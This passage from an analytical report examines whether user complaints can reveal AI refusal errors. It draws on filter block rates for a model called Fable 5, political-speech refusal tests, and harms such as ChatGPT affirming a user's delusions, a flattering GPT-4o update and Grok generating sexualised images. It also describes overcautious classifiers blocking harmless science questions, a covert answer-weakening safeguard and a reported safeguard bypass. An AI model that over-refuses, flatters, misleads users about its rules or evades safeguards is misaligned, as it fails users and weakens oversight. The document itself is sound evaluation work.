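The testers also used only one client program, Claude Code, which returned an error message that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on how outside evaluators dealt with Fable 5, instead describes Claude Code as switching to Opus 4.8 automatically. A user with another version or other settings might therefore have received a useful answer to the same request. The filter's decision would be the same in both cases, but a user who got the error message would have far more reason to complain.

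### One filter, five block rates

Organisations that test AI models for a living ran into the same filter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects their figures, which vary enormously:

| Who measured | What they counted | Share blocked or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions in early use | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks from ten tests of economically useful work | About 8% |
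| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| The 120-question test | Exam questions, half of them on biology, chemistry or medicine | 36% |
| Vals AI | Questions on biology and cybersecurity | Nearly 100% |

Most of the fallbacks that Artificial Analysis recorded were on science questions. Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the pair got 93.18% right. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. The difference comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37% of the set. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers mostly other kinds of work, the same change in scoring lowered the model's score by only about a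 fifth of a percentage point.

Anthropic's 5% and the testers' 36% can both be right. In the 120-question test, the filter blocked 43 of the 60 questions on biology, chemistry and medicine, or 72%. If one session in 25 included a single question of that kind and no other session triggered the filter, a 72% block rate would interrupt about 3% of all sessions. A microbiologist would find the model almost useless for work even though most users would rarely see a fallback.

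The 5% is not an over-refusal rate either, because it includes blocks of requests that were dangerous, and a session with one block counts the same as a session with fifty. Anthropic published the figure on launch day, so it must come from use before the public release. The filters, the users and their questions have changed since then.

### Where complaints and tests agreed

The complaints and the tests agreed on biology. Sanfilippo claimed, without giving a figure, that the filters "often" blocked medical questions, and the filter blocked 8 of the 15 medical questions in the test. Unutmaz's example of the word "cancer" looked like an exaggeration, but the filter also blocked a question about giraffes. The agreement carries some weight because the complainants chose prompts from their own work, while the testers took theirs from an old exam file.

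Complaints and test results seemed to conflict on computer security. Users complained that the classifier interfered with their work, yet it blocked none of the 15 security questions in the test. The most likely explanation is that exam questions about security look nothing like that work. Anthropic designed the classifier to catch attempts to carry out parts of an attack, such as scouting a network or exploiting a flaw, and routine programming resembles those attempts more than a multiple-choice question about concepts does. Vals AI's result supports this explanation, because nearly 100% of its cybersecurity questions were refused.

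The security filter looked accurate on the 120 questions. The complaints included a refused résumé, but they couldn't show whether that refusal was typical or unusual. Neither source covers the stricter security classifier that Anthropic added in July.

In chemistry, by contrast, the filter blocked 9 of the 15 questions, including one on infrared spectroscopy, a standard way to work out a molecule's structure. But the complaints that journalists picked up were about proteins, cancer and medicine. Perhaps fewer chemists tried the model in those three days, or journalists found a refused question about cancer more newsworthy.

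Neither complaints nor tests could detect the hidden safeguard, which weakened answers. A test that only records whether the model answered would count a weakened answer as a success. To detect the weakening, outsiders would have needed the same model without the safeguard, which Anthropic had not given them.

### What the complaints added

Anthropic knew it had launched Fable 5 with most biology blocked, so it learned nothing new about what it had built from a complaint that the model would not discuss prions. In its post on redeploying the model, the company later explained that it had also made the safety margin in cybersecurity much larger than in any earlier launch.

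The résumé complaint was more informative. Editing a résumé is not an offensive cybersecurity technique under any reading of the policy, so the complaint pointed to a real malfunction. A developer can replay such a case and add similar examples to the classifier's training data. One report of this kind is more useful to an engineer than hundreds of complaints that biology doesn't work.

Complaints clearly changed the policy on hidden safeguards. Anthropic reversed it about a day after the protest began and conceded the critics' main point in its apology. Measuring error rates would not have had that effect, because the critics were objecting to the secrecy.

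The part that complaints played in the biology update of 7 August is much harder to establish. In its account of the update, Anthropic says that it rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It also invites users to keep sending feedback, but doesn't say how many reports it had received or what it had learned from them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September, presents the improved safeguards as a response to customer feedback. On its help page, the company also says that reports of wrongly blocked requests help it narrow the filters.

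These statements are plausible, but Anthropic had other ways to find its mistakes. It required all traffic on the new models to be stored for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. That gave it a far larger collection of blocked requests than users could send in. Before anyone complained, it had also promised to narrow the filters. Complaints may have made the work more urgent or shown the engineers where to start, but Anthropic has published nothing that shows how much difference they made.

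### From the August update to Fable 5.2

The August update was meant to let Fable 5 help with everyday health and education, such as explaining lab results or teaching biology. Anthropic reported at the time that biology-related fallbacks overall had dropped by 85%. In September, it gave the same figure for a narrower measure, saying the biology safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

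Suppose the old filter produced 1,000 biology fallbacks, 900 on harmless elementary questions and 100 on professional research. If the update cut the first group by 85% and left the second unchanged, the total would fall by about 77%, to 235. Both of Anthropic's figures can be right only if nearly all the original fallbacks were on elementary questions, or if the update also let through many other biology requests.

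The cybersecurity figures have a similar problem. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives, and later in the same announcement about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session. Part of the improvement comes from Anthropic's new policy of letting the model look for software vulnerabilities. A filter that permits more will block fewer requests even if it is no better at telling harmless ones from harmful ones.

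Anthropic's definition of a false positive has also changed. In August it included blocks within the safety margin, but the definition in the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 covers only uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". A nurse whose question falls within the margin is blocked either way, but the block counts as a false positive only under the August definition.

Still, the direction of change is fairly clear. By September, Anthropic listed biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, along with distillation and the development of advanced AI models. Cybersecurity was not on that list, and on the help page Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates there, even though the model can assist with routine security tasks. According to the system card, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude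 Opus 5.

The current version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable still has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos, the same model with looser restrictions. A biologist who complains about Fable 5.2 today may be reporting a mistake or objecting to having to apply. The 120 questions would help to separate the two, because they cover topics, such as giraffes, that don't require special access. The testers designed their scripts so that others could repeat the test.

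### Why Anthropic's own tests looked so good

While users were complaining in June, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" in the document it had published with Fable 5. Both can be true because the tests and the complaints concerned different requests. Anthropic had tested harmless prompts related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity. The complaints were mostly about classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, which can block a request even if the model would have answered it.

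Later results follow the same pattern. In July, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 among the recent models with the lowest over-refusal rates. In September, it said that Mythos 5.1 "rarely over-refused" harmless requests on sensitive topics, though it also gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. That test used the version with looser safeguards, so it reflects the model's own judgement, but requests to Fable 5.1 also have to pass the classifiers.

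The best-known public tests of over-refusal, XSTest from 2023 and OR-Bench from 2024, are older than any of these systems. They consist largely of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The question about giraffes doesn't sound dangerous, so such tests could easily have missed the worst of Fable 5's over-refusal. In this case, the complaints reflected customers' experience better than the developer's headline result did.

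### A pattern that no single user would see

Other refusal errors hardly appear in complaints. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) gives an example. In March 2026 the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. This was its first evaluation of language models.

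The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place it picked four targets, such as a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government in general. It then asked every model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each target, five times each, for a total of up to 2,000 requests per group of places.

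On average, the models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive group and 34% for the restrictive group. The Board sent its requests in English from an Australian address, mostly to computers in the United States, so none of the restrictive laws applied to the person asking.

A separate AI system sorted the replies into refusals and fulfilled requests. It agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a sample the Board had set aside for checking. The Board also counted evasions as refusals, including limericks that contained no criticism. A user who received one of these might well think the model was just bad at writing funny poems, and so not think to complain.

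Even an open refusal gives the user little evidence of whether the model treats similar requests consistently. Some models refused to criticise leaders such as Xi Jinping or Saudi Arabia's crown prince, citing a general rule against criticising named leaders. The same models wrote flyers against Donald Trump or King Charles III without mentioning the rule. Someone who asked only about Xi would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. The inconsistency appears only when somebody sends the same request with the names changed.

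It is harder to say whether these refusals were errors, because the Board judged them by international human rights law rather than each developer's stated policy, and several of these developers tell users to obey local laws. But refusing to criticise one country's president and not another's is hard to defend as a general rule against criticising leaders.

The study has limits. It used only two wordings for this comparison, and the Board picked the ten places by hand. Their leaders differ in how much has been written about them in English as well as in the laws that protect them. The Board found no significant difference in refusal rates when it asked the models for opinions about leaders and governments instead of flyers and poems. It also tested the underlying models, with the cloud services' optional content filters switched off, instead of the apps most people use. The Board says it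 cannot tell what caused the gap.

Complaints could easily have misled readers about which leaders the models protect more. Suppose users ask for 100,000 flyers and poems about leaders in the permissive group and 2,000 about leaders in the restrictive group. At the rates the Board found, the models would refuse 14,000 requests about the permissive group and 680 about the restrictive one. If users reported 1% of refusals, there would be 140 complaints about the permissive group and about 7 about the restrictive one. Someone reading them would conclude that AI models especially protect democratic governments. The real imbalance would probably be even harder to see, because a person in Thailand who wanted a flyer against the king would have good reason not to mention it in a complaint.

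## Can complaints reveal requests that a model should have refused?

When a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the user usually knows it at once and has a reason to complain. Someone who asks for a scam message and gets one has no reason to complain, and reporting the answer would mean admitting to the scam. The recipient sees a text from an unknown number, with nothing in it to show that an AI model wrote it.

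Under-refusals therefore lead to complaints only when someone other than a satisfied user finds out about them. Who might find out depends on whom the answer harms.

### When the user is harmed

Some harmful answers hurt the person who asked, and in the United States that person or a relative can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation* reports that the FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT over roughly a year ending in summer 2025, when the chatbot had about 700 million weekly users worldwide. Some people complained that they couldn't cancel a subscription or had paid a fake ChatGPT site. Others blamed bad advice for a sick puppy or burned skin.

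In March 2025 a woman in Utah complained to the FTC that ChatGPT was telling her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, that he should not take his prescribed medication and that his parents were dangerous. She had first looked for a phone number for OpenAI and couldn't find one. Her son probably saw nothing to complain about, since the chatbot was agreeing with him. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, hers was one of seven complaints to the agency that blamed chatbots for causing or worsening delusions.

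Some users complained on their own behalf, but only after they stopped believing the chatbot. A user in Florida who had treated ChatGPT as a therapist and spiritual mentor wrote to the FTC after deciding that the whole experience was artificial. People who still believe what a chatbot told them will be missing from the complaints.

Other cases become known through a hospital or a court. Gizmodo describes a 60-year-old man who became psychotic from bromide poisoning after ChatGPT wrongly told him he could safely take bromide to cut down on table salt. In August 2025, the family of a 16-year-old boy who had killed himself sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

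Not all of these are refusal errors, since the man who wanted to eat less salt needed a correct answer rather than a refusal. The complaints are also unverified, and most complaints about AI companies concern something else. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* found about 200 in the FTC's database by September 2025, including many about usage limits and a lack of customer service. The FTC doesn't respond to each complaint but uses them to decide where to investigate.

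### When someone else is harmed

Fraud victims usually discover their losses, but many never report them. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $3 billion to fraud in 2025 (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*). The FTC estimated that they actually lost between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion, so they reported between 2.5% and 22% of the money. These figures include fraud committed without AI. Victims who do report a scam can rarely tell whether a chatbot helped write it, so their reports will not reach the company whose model answered the request.

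Victims of sexual images may not know the images exist. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) notes that people often make or share them without the victim's knowledge. The scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, was unusual because Grok posted its images publicly, in reply to the users who asked for them.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) traces the surge to 31 December 2025, when Musk, who owns X, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine.

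Victims protested on X. "Immediately delete this," one woman wrote on 5 January about a sexualised image of herself. Several governments opened investigations, and on 8 January X restricted Grok's image generation to paying users. About a week later, X announced that Grok's X account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. The protests worked quickly because people could see the pictures. The new limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private and victims could not see them.

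Formal complaints gave almost no idea of the scale. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) shows that the British regulator received 17 complaints about deepfakes, revenge porn or AI undressing across all platforms in 2025, and 11 in 2026 up to 29 January. Conger and colleagues estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images of women. If only 1% of them showed women in Britain, that would be 18,000 images. Many victims will have complained to X or the police instead, since Ofcom doesn't investigate individual complaints.

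Australia had a similar gap. Its online safety regulator, eSafety (2026), received 55 reports of digitally altered intimate images in the second half of 2025, up from 25 a year earlier. On 9 January, eSafety announced that reports about Grok had risen "from almost none to several" in a couple of weeks. Two days later, a member of the public asked eSafety to consider how much abusive material Grok was generating, as well as the number of complaints. eSafety opened an investigation that month, partly because of reports from specialists such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child safety organisation.

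Researchers estimated the scale by collecting the images themselves:

| Who measured | Dates in 2025–26 | What they examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Random sample of 20,000 images | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
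| AI Forensics | Published 5 January | Over 20,000 images | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | 50,041 conversations with images | Intimate images of real people, made on request | 3% |

The first three figures are more consistent than they seem. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. That suggests about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal clothing, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found.

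The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had the broadest definition, which included anyone in swimwear. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classed 12,995 of its 20,000 sampled images (65%) as sexualised, then applied that share to a total of about 4.6 million to estimate roughly 3 million sexualised images. With a random sample of that size, chance would shift the 65% by less than one percentage point. The definition, which would count a picture of Musk in a bikini, affects the estimate far more.

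In the last study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) looked at a narrower question, after X had introduced its limits. They collected about 2 million public Grok conversations by checking Grok's replies at random times of day. An AI model examined the 50,041 conversations with usable images and flagged 2,643. A human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 of the flagged conversations, a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had made one. In 57 of those 1,526, the user claimed to be the person pictured, so consent was possible.

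The 3% can't be compared with the earlier 65% to judge whether X's limits worked, because the definitions are so different. The 3% may also be too low. The AI model missed very few cases in a check of 200 conversations, but it had labelled only 100 of them harmless. If it missed 1% of the roughly 47,400 conversations it didn't flag, there were about 470 more cases, and the true share was about 4%. The study also left out 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, perhaps because X had removed them for breaking its rules.

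Even so, the study revealed things that no victim could have reported, because a victim sees one picture and perhaps the name of one user. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so blocking a few accounts would have stopped a sizable share of the abuse.

Victims who did report images often got little help. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit of X in which reports of non-consensual sexual content led to no removals within three weeks, while copyright complaints got similar content removed quickly. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the US FTC now invites victims to report any platform that hasn't removed an image 48 hours after they asked. This should help people who have found an image, but the reports will record slow removals, not how often an AI model makes such images.

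### One report that took a model offline

Rare and severe harms, such as those from a weapon or a large cyberattack, are the hardest to learn about from complaints. An attacker who gets useful help from a model will keep quiet, and the company under attack sees an intruder on its network but not the conversation that helped the intruder. By the time anyone could complain, the damage may be enormous. Finding these failures therefore depends on experts who look for weaknesses before an attacker exploits them.

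In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to bypass the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. After the US government learned of their report, it applied export controls to Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, on 12 June. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

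The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the stricter classifier, which flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reported that this classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

Fable 5 was taken offline within three days of its launch because of one expert report of a bypass. Users complained loudly about its biology refusals over the same three days, and Anthropic relaxed the biology filter about eight weeks later. It makes sense to treat the two kinds of report differently because a wrongful refusal affects one user at a time, while a bypass works for anyone who learns it. The number of wrongful refusals therefore matters, but even a single report of a bypass can matter a great deal.

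But a confirmed bypass can be minor, as Anthropic argued this one was. In its tests, less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, even the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic described the work the bypass allowed as routine defensive security, which Fable 5 blocked only because of its wide safety margin. The answers were under-refusals by Anthropic's policy, but they gave an attacker nothing that other models wouldn't provide.

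If other models could already do the same work, stopping Fable 5 from doing it protected very little. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its comparison covered only the results in Amazon's report, not everything the technique might have unlocked. Anthropic also said that government testers had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Expert reports, like complaints, can lead a developer to overcorrect. If Anthropic was right, a minor finding led to users losing the model for 19 days and then getting a filter that interrupted more of their harmless work.

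### Tuning a filter to complaints

A developer that adjusts its filter to reduce complaints will tend to make it too loose. Take the earlier invented system, with its 990,000 harmless requests and 10,000 harmful ones, and suppose users report 1% of wrongful refusals and nobody reports a harmful answer. The developer then tries a looser filter:

| | Original filter | Looser filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
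| Harmless requests refused | 4,950 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Harmful requests answered | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| All errors | 5,950 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Complaints | About 50 | 10 | 0 |

With the looser filter, complaints fall by 80% while harmful answers double. A manager who saw only the complaints would call the change a success, and would get the fewest complaints by switching the filter off.

The looser filter prevents 3,950 wrongful refusals but allows 1,000 more harmful answers, so it is worthwhile if one harmful answer does less damage than about four wrongful refusals. That may be true when the harmful answer is a rude limerick, but plainly not when it helps someone make a nerve agent. Comparing the filters by their total errors doesn't show which is better, because the total counts a refused homework question and a recipe for a weapon as equally bad.

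If people reported harmful answers at the same 1% rate as wrongful refusals, instead of not at all, complaints would still fall after the change, from about 60 to 30. Complaints would rise only if people reported more than 3.95% of harmful answers, about four times that rate.

### An update that users liked

The sycophantic ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a real case of this kind, although it involved flattery rather than refusals. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, partly to make better use of user feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model wrote answers to prompts, several reward signals scored them, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

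The new signal seemed useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The warning signs before launch were weak. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

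OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on 25 April, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it had made several changes at once, so the button ratings may have been only part of the cause. Feedback also helped to uncover the problem. Users' combined ratings favoured the flattering model, but users who described particular conversations online made the fault obvious. A mother who writes that a chatbot told her son to stop his medication gives a developer far more information than one thumbs-down among thousands of thumbs-up.

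Ratings could loosen a filter in the same way. Liu and colleagues found users thanking chatbots for answering requests they should have declined, and a developer that trained on such thanks would reward under-refusal. But Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that rewarding a model for refusing malicious requests can make it refuse too much.

### Finding harmful answers without complaints

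A developer can find under-refusals by having experts send requests that the system should refuse. Because the testers know how many they sent, they can calculate an error rate. In the invented example, the original filter answers 10% of harmful requests and the looser one answers 20%. Given 200 harmful test prompts, the original would answer about 20 and the looser one about 40. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the test would reveal a change that could not be seen in the complaints from a million requests.

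The result applies only to the kinds of request the testers thought of, and an attacker may think of others, so developers also invite outsiders to look for weaknesses. Software companies have long run bug bounties, which pay people who find a security flaw and report it privately. A bounty gives someone who has discovered a bypass a reason to tell the developer instead of using or selling it. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a similar channel for cybersecurity bypasses on HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes, though its announcement didn't mention payment.

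The number of bounty reports is no better a measure of the error rate than the number of complaints, because it depends on the reward and on how many people are looking. Each report has to be judged by what the bypass makes possible. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have proposed scoring a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion.

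To learn how often harmful answers occur in ordinary use, someone has to review a random sample of real conversations, including those nobody complained about. In a sample of 50,000 answered requests from the invented system, reviewers would find about 51 harmful answers under the original filter and about 101 under the looser one. An AI model can screen the conversations first, as in the Grok study, where one cut 50,041 conversations to 2,643 for the human reviewer. Reviewers should also read a good number of the unflagged conversations to learn how much the model misses.

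Outsiders can draw such a sample only where conversations are public and the platform allows it. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its collection of data from X, and a court dismissed the case. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems. Only the developer can sample private chats, and it has to protect users' privacy when it does.

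Random sampling works poorly for the rarest harms. If one answer in 10 million gave real help with a weapon, reviewers would need to sample 30 million answers for a 95% chance of including at least one. Developers have to rely instead on expert testing, bounties and automated checks of all their traffic.

Investigators can also work backwards from a known harm if the records still exist. Ezell and colleagues note that voluntary incident databases usually lack sensitive details such as an AI agent's written reasoning. They recommend that developers keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request. Regulators can demand information without waiting for complaints, as the FTC did when it subpoenaed two AI developers in October 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

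## What would a sound reporting channel for refusal errors need?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let users report a refusal they think is wrong, and the companies collect much of what a reviewer would want to know. But their help pages don't show how many reports arrive or how many turn out to be right.

### What users can report now

When a classifier blocks a request on a Fable model, Anthropic asks users to press "Send feedback" if the request has nothing to do with the restricted subjects, or if the classifier keeps blocking legitimate work. Users can also give any answer a thumbs-down. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a thumbs rating stores the entire conversation for up to five years, and Anthropic unlinks it from the user's ID before using it. The stored copy leaves out raw content from connectors, which link the chatbot to services such as Google Drive.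 Because the classifiers check that content, a report can lack the text that triggered the block.

Anthropic also has an appeal form, but according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the form is for people whose accounts have been banned. Organisations on hold can request a review, and users who think a warning was mistaken can send an email. None of these options lets users appeal a single refused question.

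OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* also recommends the thumbs-down button. If the system repeatedly blocks a clearly harmless or authorised request, it asks users to send OpenAI Support the exact safety message, the model and product, the time and time zone, the request ID and a brief, redacted description of the task. This is close to a proper incident report, but a reviewer can't replay the original request from a description alone. Users can report harmful answers separately, through the "Safety or Legal concern" option under the thumbs-down button or a web form.

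Google's Gemini app has "Good response" and "Bad response" buttons, with optional reasons such as "Offensive / Unsafe". According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, the app sends the conversation with the rating, trained staff review it, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. People with school accounts and some work accounts can rate a response but can't add an explanation. In AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, a report also includes the model and its settings, according to Google's *Feedback*.

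Users' own archives are public but contain little detail. In one entry in the *OpenAI Content Policy Misapplication Archive*, ChatGPT reportedly treated a playful prompt about "smuggling serotonin past the sadness checkpoints" as a real crime. The entry only summarises the prompt and omits the date of the refusal and the exact model version, so nobody can repeat the test properly.

The companies publish some figures about refusals, but not from these reports. Anthropic has published the share of sessions in which Fable 5's safeguards triggered, the fall in biology fallbacks after its August update, and over-refusal rates on its own test prompts. Social networks in the European Union already disclose how many moderation decisions users appeal and how many the platforms reverse, so chatbot companies should be able to publish similar figures.

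### What a report should contain

Each item in a report prevents a particular mistake in reviewing it:

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The request, earlier messages, files and stored memory, with the user's consent | The reviewer replays only the last question and gets an answer |
| The full reply, with any notice of a switch | A partial or weakened answer looks like an ordinary one |
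| The model that answered and the version of the filter | The reviewer tests a filter that has since changed |
| The time and the request ID | Duplicates and invented refusals stay in the count |
| The account's level of access | The reviewer applies the wrong policy |
| The user's stated purpose | The reviewer can't separate a filter's mistake from a user who needs special access |
| The user's reason for objecting | Complaints about the policy inflate the number of errors |

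A June 2026 bug report by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, shows why reports need context. As *It blocked us at 'hello'* recounts, Famulare found that Fable 5 switched to the weaker model on the first turn of nearly every session, even when the message was "Hello". A report containing only that word would have been useless, because something else in the classifier's input probably caused the switch.

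Users can't report the classifier's version because they can't see it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the data that a refused request returns to a customer's software include the model and usually one of five categories, such as "bio" or "cyber", but not the classifier's version. The model's name doesn't identify that version, because the classifier can change separately. Including a version number in each reply would solve this, and the feedback button could attach it automatically.

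The level of access matters because developers don't treat all accounts alike. Anthropic runs verification programmes that loosen restrictions for approved cybersecurity and life-science work. It says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that it also considers "a range of account trust signals" to reduce false positives. Two people could therefore send the same request and correctly get different results.

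A stated purpose is harder to use fairly. Suppose a user asks how a toxin damages nerve cells, the filter blocks the question, and the user then explains in a complaint that they are a neurologist preparing a lecture. The filter did not have that explanation. The reviewer should first decide whether the refusal followed the policy given the information the system had, and then whether the policy would allow the request from a verified neurologist. If both answers are yes, the filter made no mistake, but the user needs a way to prove their profession.

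### Sorting the reports

Developers would need a shared list of error types before anyone could compare their reports, much as drug regulators file reactions under standard medical terms. At present, similar labels can refer to different events, so adding up their counts would be misleading. Anthropic's "cyber" category means that a classifier declined one request, while OpenAI's "cyber_policy" error code means that the company has temporarily revoked a customer's access to certain models after suspicious activity.

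A workable list of report categories would separate outright refusals, fallbacks, partial or weakened answers, and harmful answers. Each report would also record whether the model or a classifier made the decision and, if it was a classifier, which topic it flagged. Knowing the topic helps engineers because a cooking question blocked as biology and one blocked as cybersecurity probably need different repairs.

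Request IDs make duplicate reports much easier to remove than they are in drug safety. If someone presses the button, emails support and posts a screenshot, all three reports can carry the same ID and count as one refusal. If the filter refuses two people separately, their requests have different IDs and both refusals should count, even if they typed the same words.

Request IDs also help reviewers handle organised campaigns. Suppose 400 nearly identical complaints arrive in two days after a forum post. If 150 of them match no refusal in the developer's logs, reviewers can discard those. The other 250 describe refusals that happened, and may be justified. Reviewers should label these complaints as part of a campaign, judge a random sample, and leave them out of any comparison that assumes ordinary reporting. They should not judge the fault's urgency by the number of complaints.

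Reviewers should not know who sent a report. A professor with 200,000 followers can embarrass the company, and a large customer can leave, but neither fact bears on whether the filter made a mistake. Google's *What happens when you send feedback* describes a partial version for one product, in which Google disconnects feedback from the user's account before reviewers see it. Reviewers still need to know the account's level of access, which the developer can show them without a name.

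It would also help to mix complaints with refusals that nobody complained about and to hide from the judges which are which. Judges who know they are reading complaints may become too sympathetic, or too suspicious after reading many unfounded ones.

### Counting requests and sampling refusals

Complaint counts are hard to interpret without denominators, so the developer should publish the number of requests and refusals for each topic, language and version of the model and filter. Outsiders could then run the sequential tests described earlier and see whether Portuguese speakers, for example, send more than their share of complaints.

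A developer should publish the number of affected tasks alongside the number of blocks, because the two can differ. Anthropic points out that one task can produce several refusals, since an agent and the smaller agents it directs may each trigger the filter. After a fallback, later requests can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. These requests don't trigger a block, but they still affect the user.

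Business customers can keep such counts for their own staff. They have to set this up deliberately, because refused requests come back marked as successful, so ordinary error monitoring misses them. Anthropic advises them to log every refusal and every answer from a fallback model.

Someone has to judge a random sample of refusals to learn how many are wrong. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests in a month and refuses 100,000 of them. The developer draws 1,000 refusals at random, and judges decide that 180 of them (18%) were errors. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82/1,000), or about 2.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 20%. The best estimate for the month is 18,000 wrongful refusals, or 0.18% of all requests.

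The sample also supplies the reporting probability, which complaints alone can't. If judges upheld 500 complaints about that month's refusals, users reported about 500 of 18,000 errors, or 2.8%. The developer could repeat the calculation for each language or topic to find out whose problems are going unreported.

Small groups need a larger share of the sample than they have of all refusals. If 5,000 of the 100,000 refusals were in Portuguese, a simple random sample of 1,000 would include only about 50 of them. The developer could instead judge 500 Portuguese refusals and 500 others. Suppose 37% of the Portuguese refusals and 17% of the others were wrong. The overall share of wrong refusals is then 0.05 × 37% + 0.95 × 17%, which is again 18%. A plain average of the two rates would give 27%, because it would count Portuguese refusals as half of the total.

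The margin of error accounts only for chance, not for judges' mistakes. Suppose judges recognise 90% of wrongful refusals but also mark 5% of correct refusals as wrong. If they mark 18% of all refusals as wrong, the true share is (0.18 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 15%, which lies outside the interval. The developer can measure the judges' mistakes by slipping in cases that a panel of specialists has already settled.

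### Looking for harmful answers

A sample of 1,000 works for refusals because errors are common among them, but harmful answers are much rarer among answered requests. In the invented system from the start of the report, 1,000 of 986,050 answers were harmful, or about one in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 answers would include one harmful answer on average, and would have a 36% chance of including none. If the judges found none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 3,000 harmful answers.

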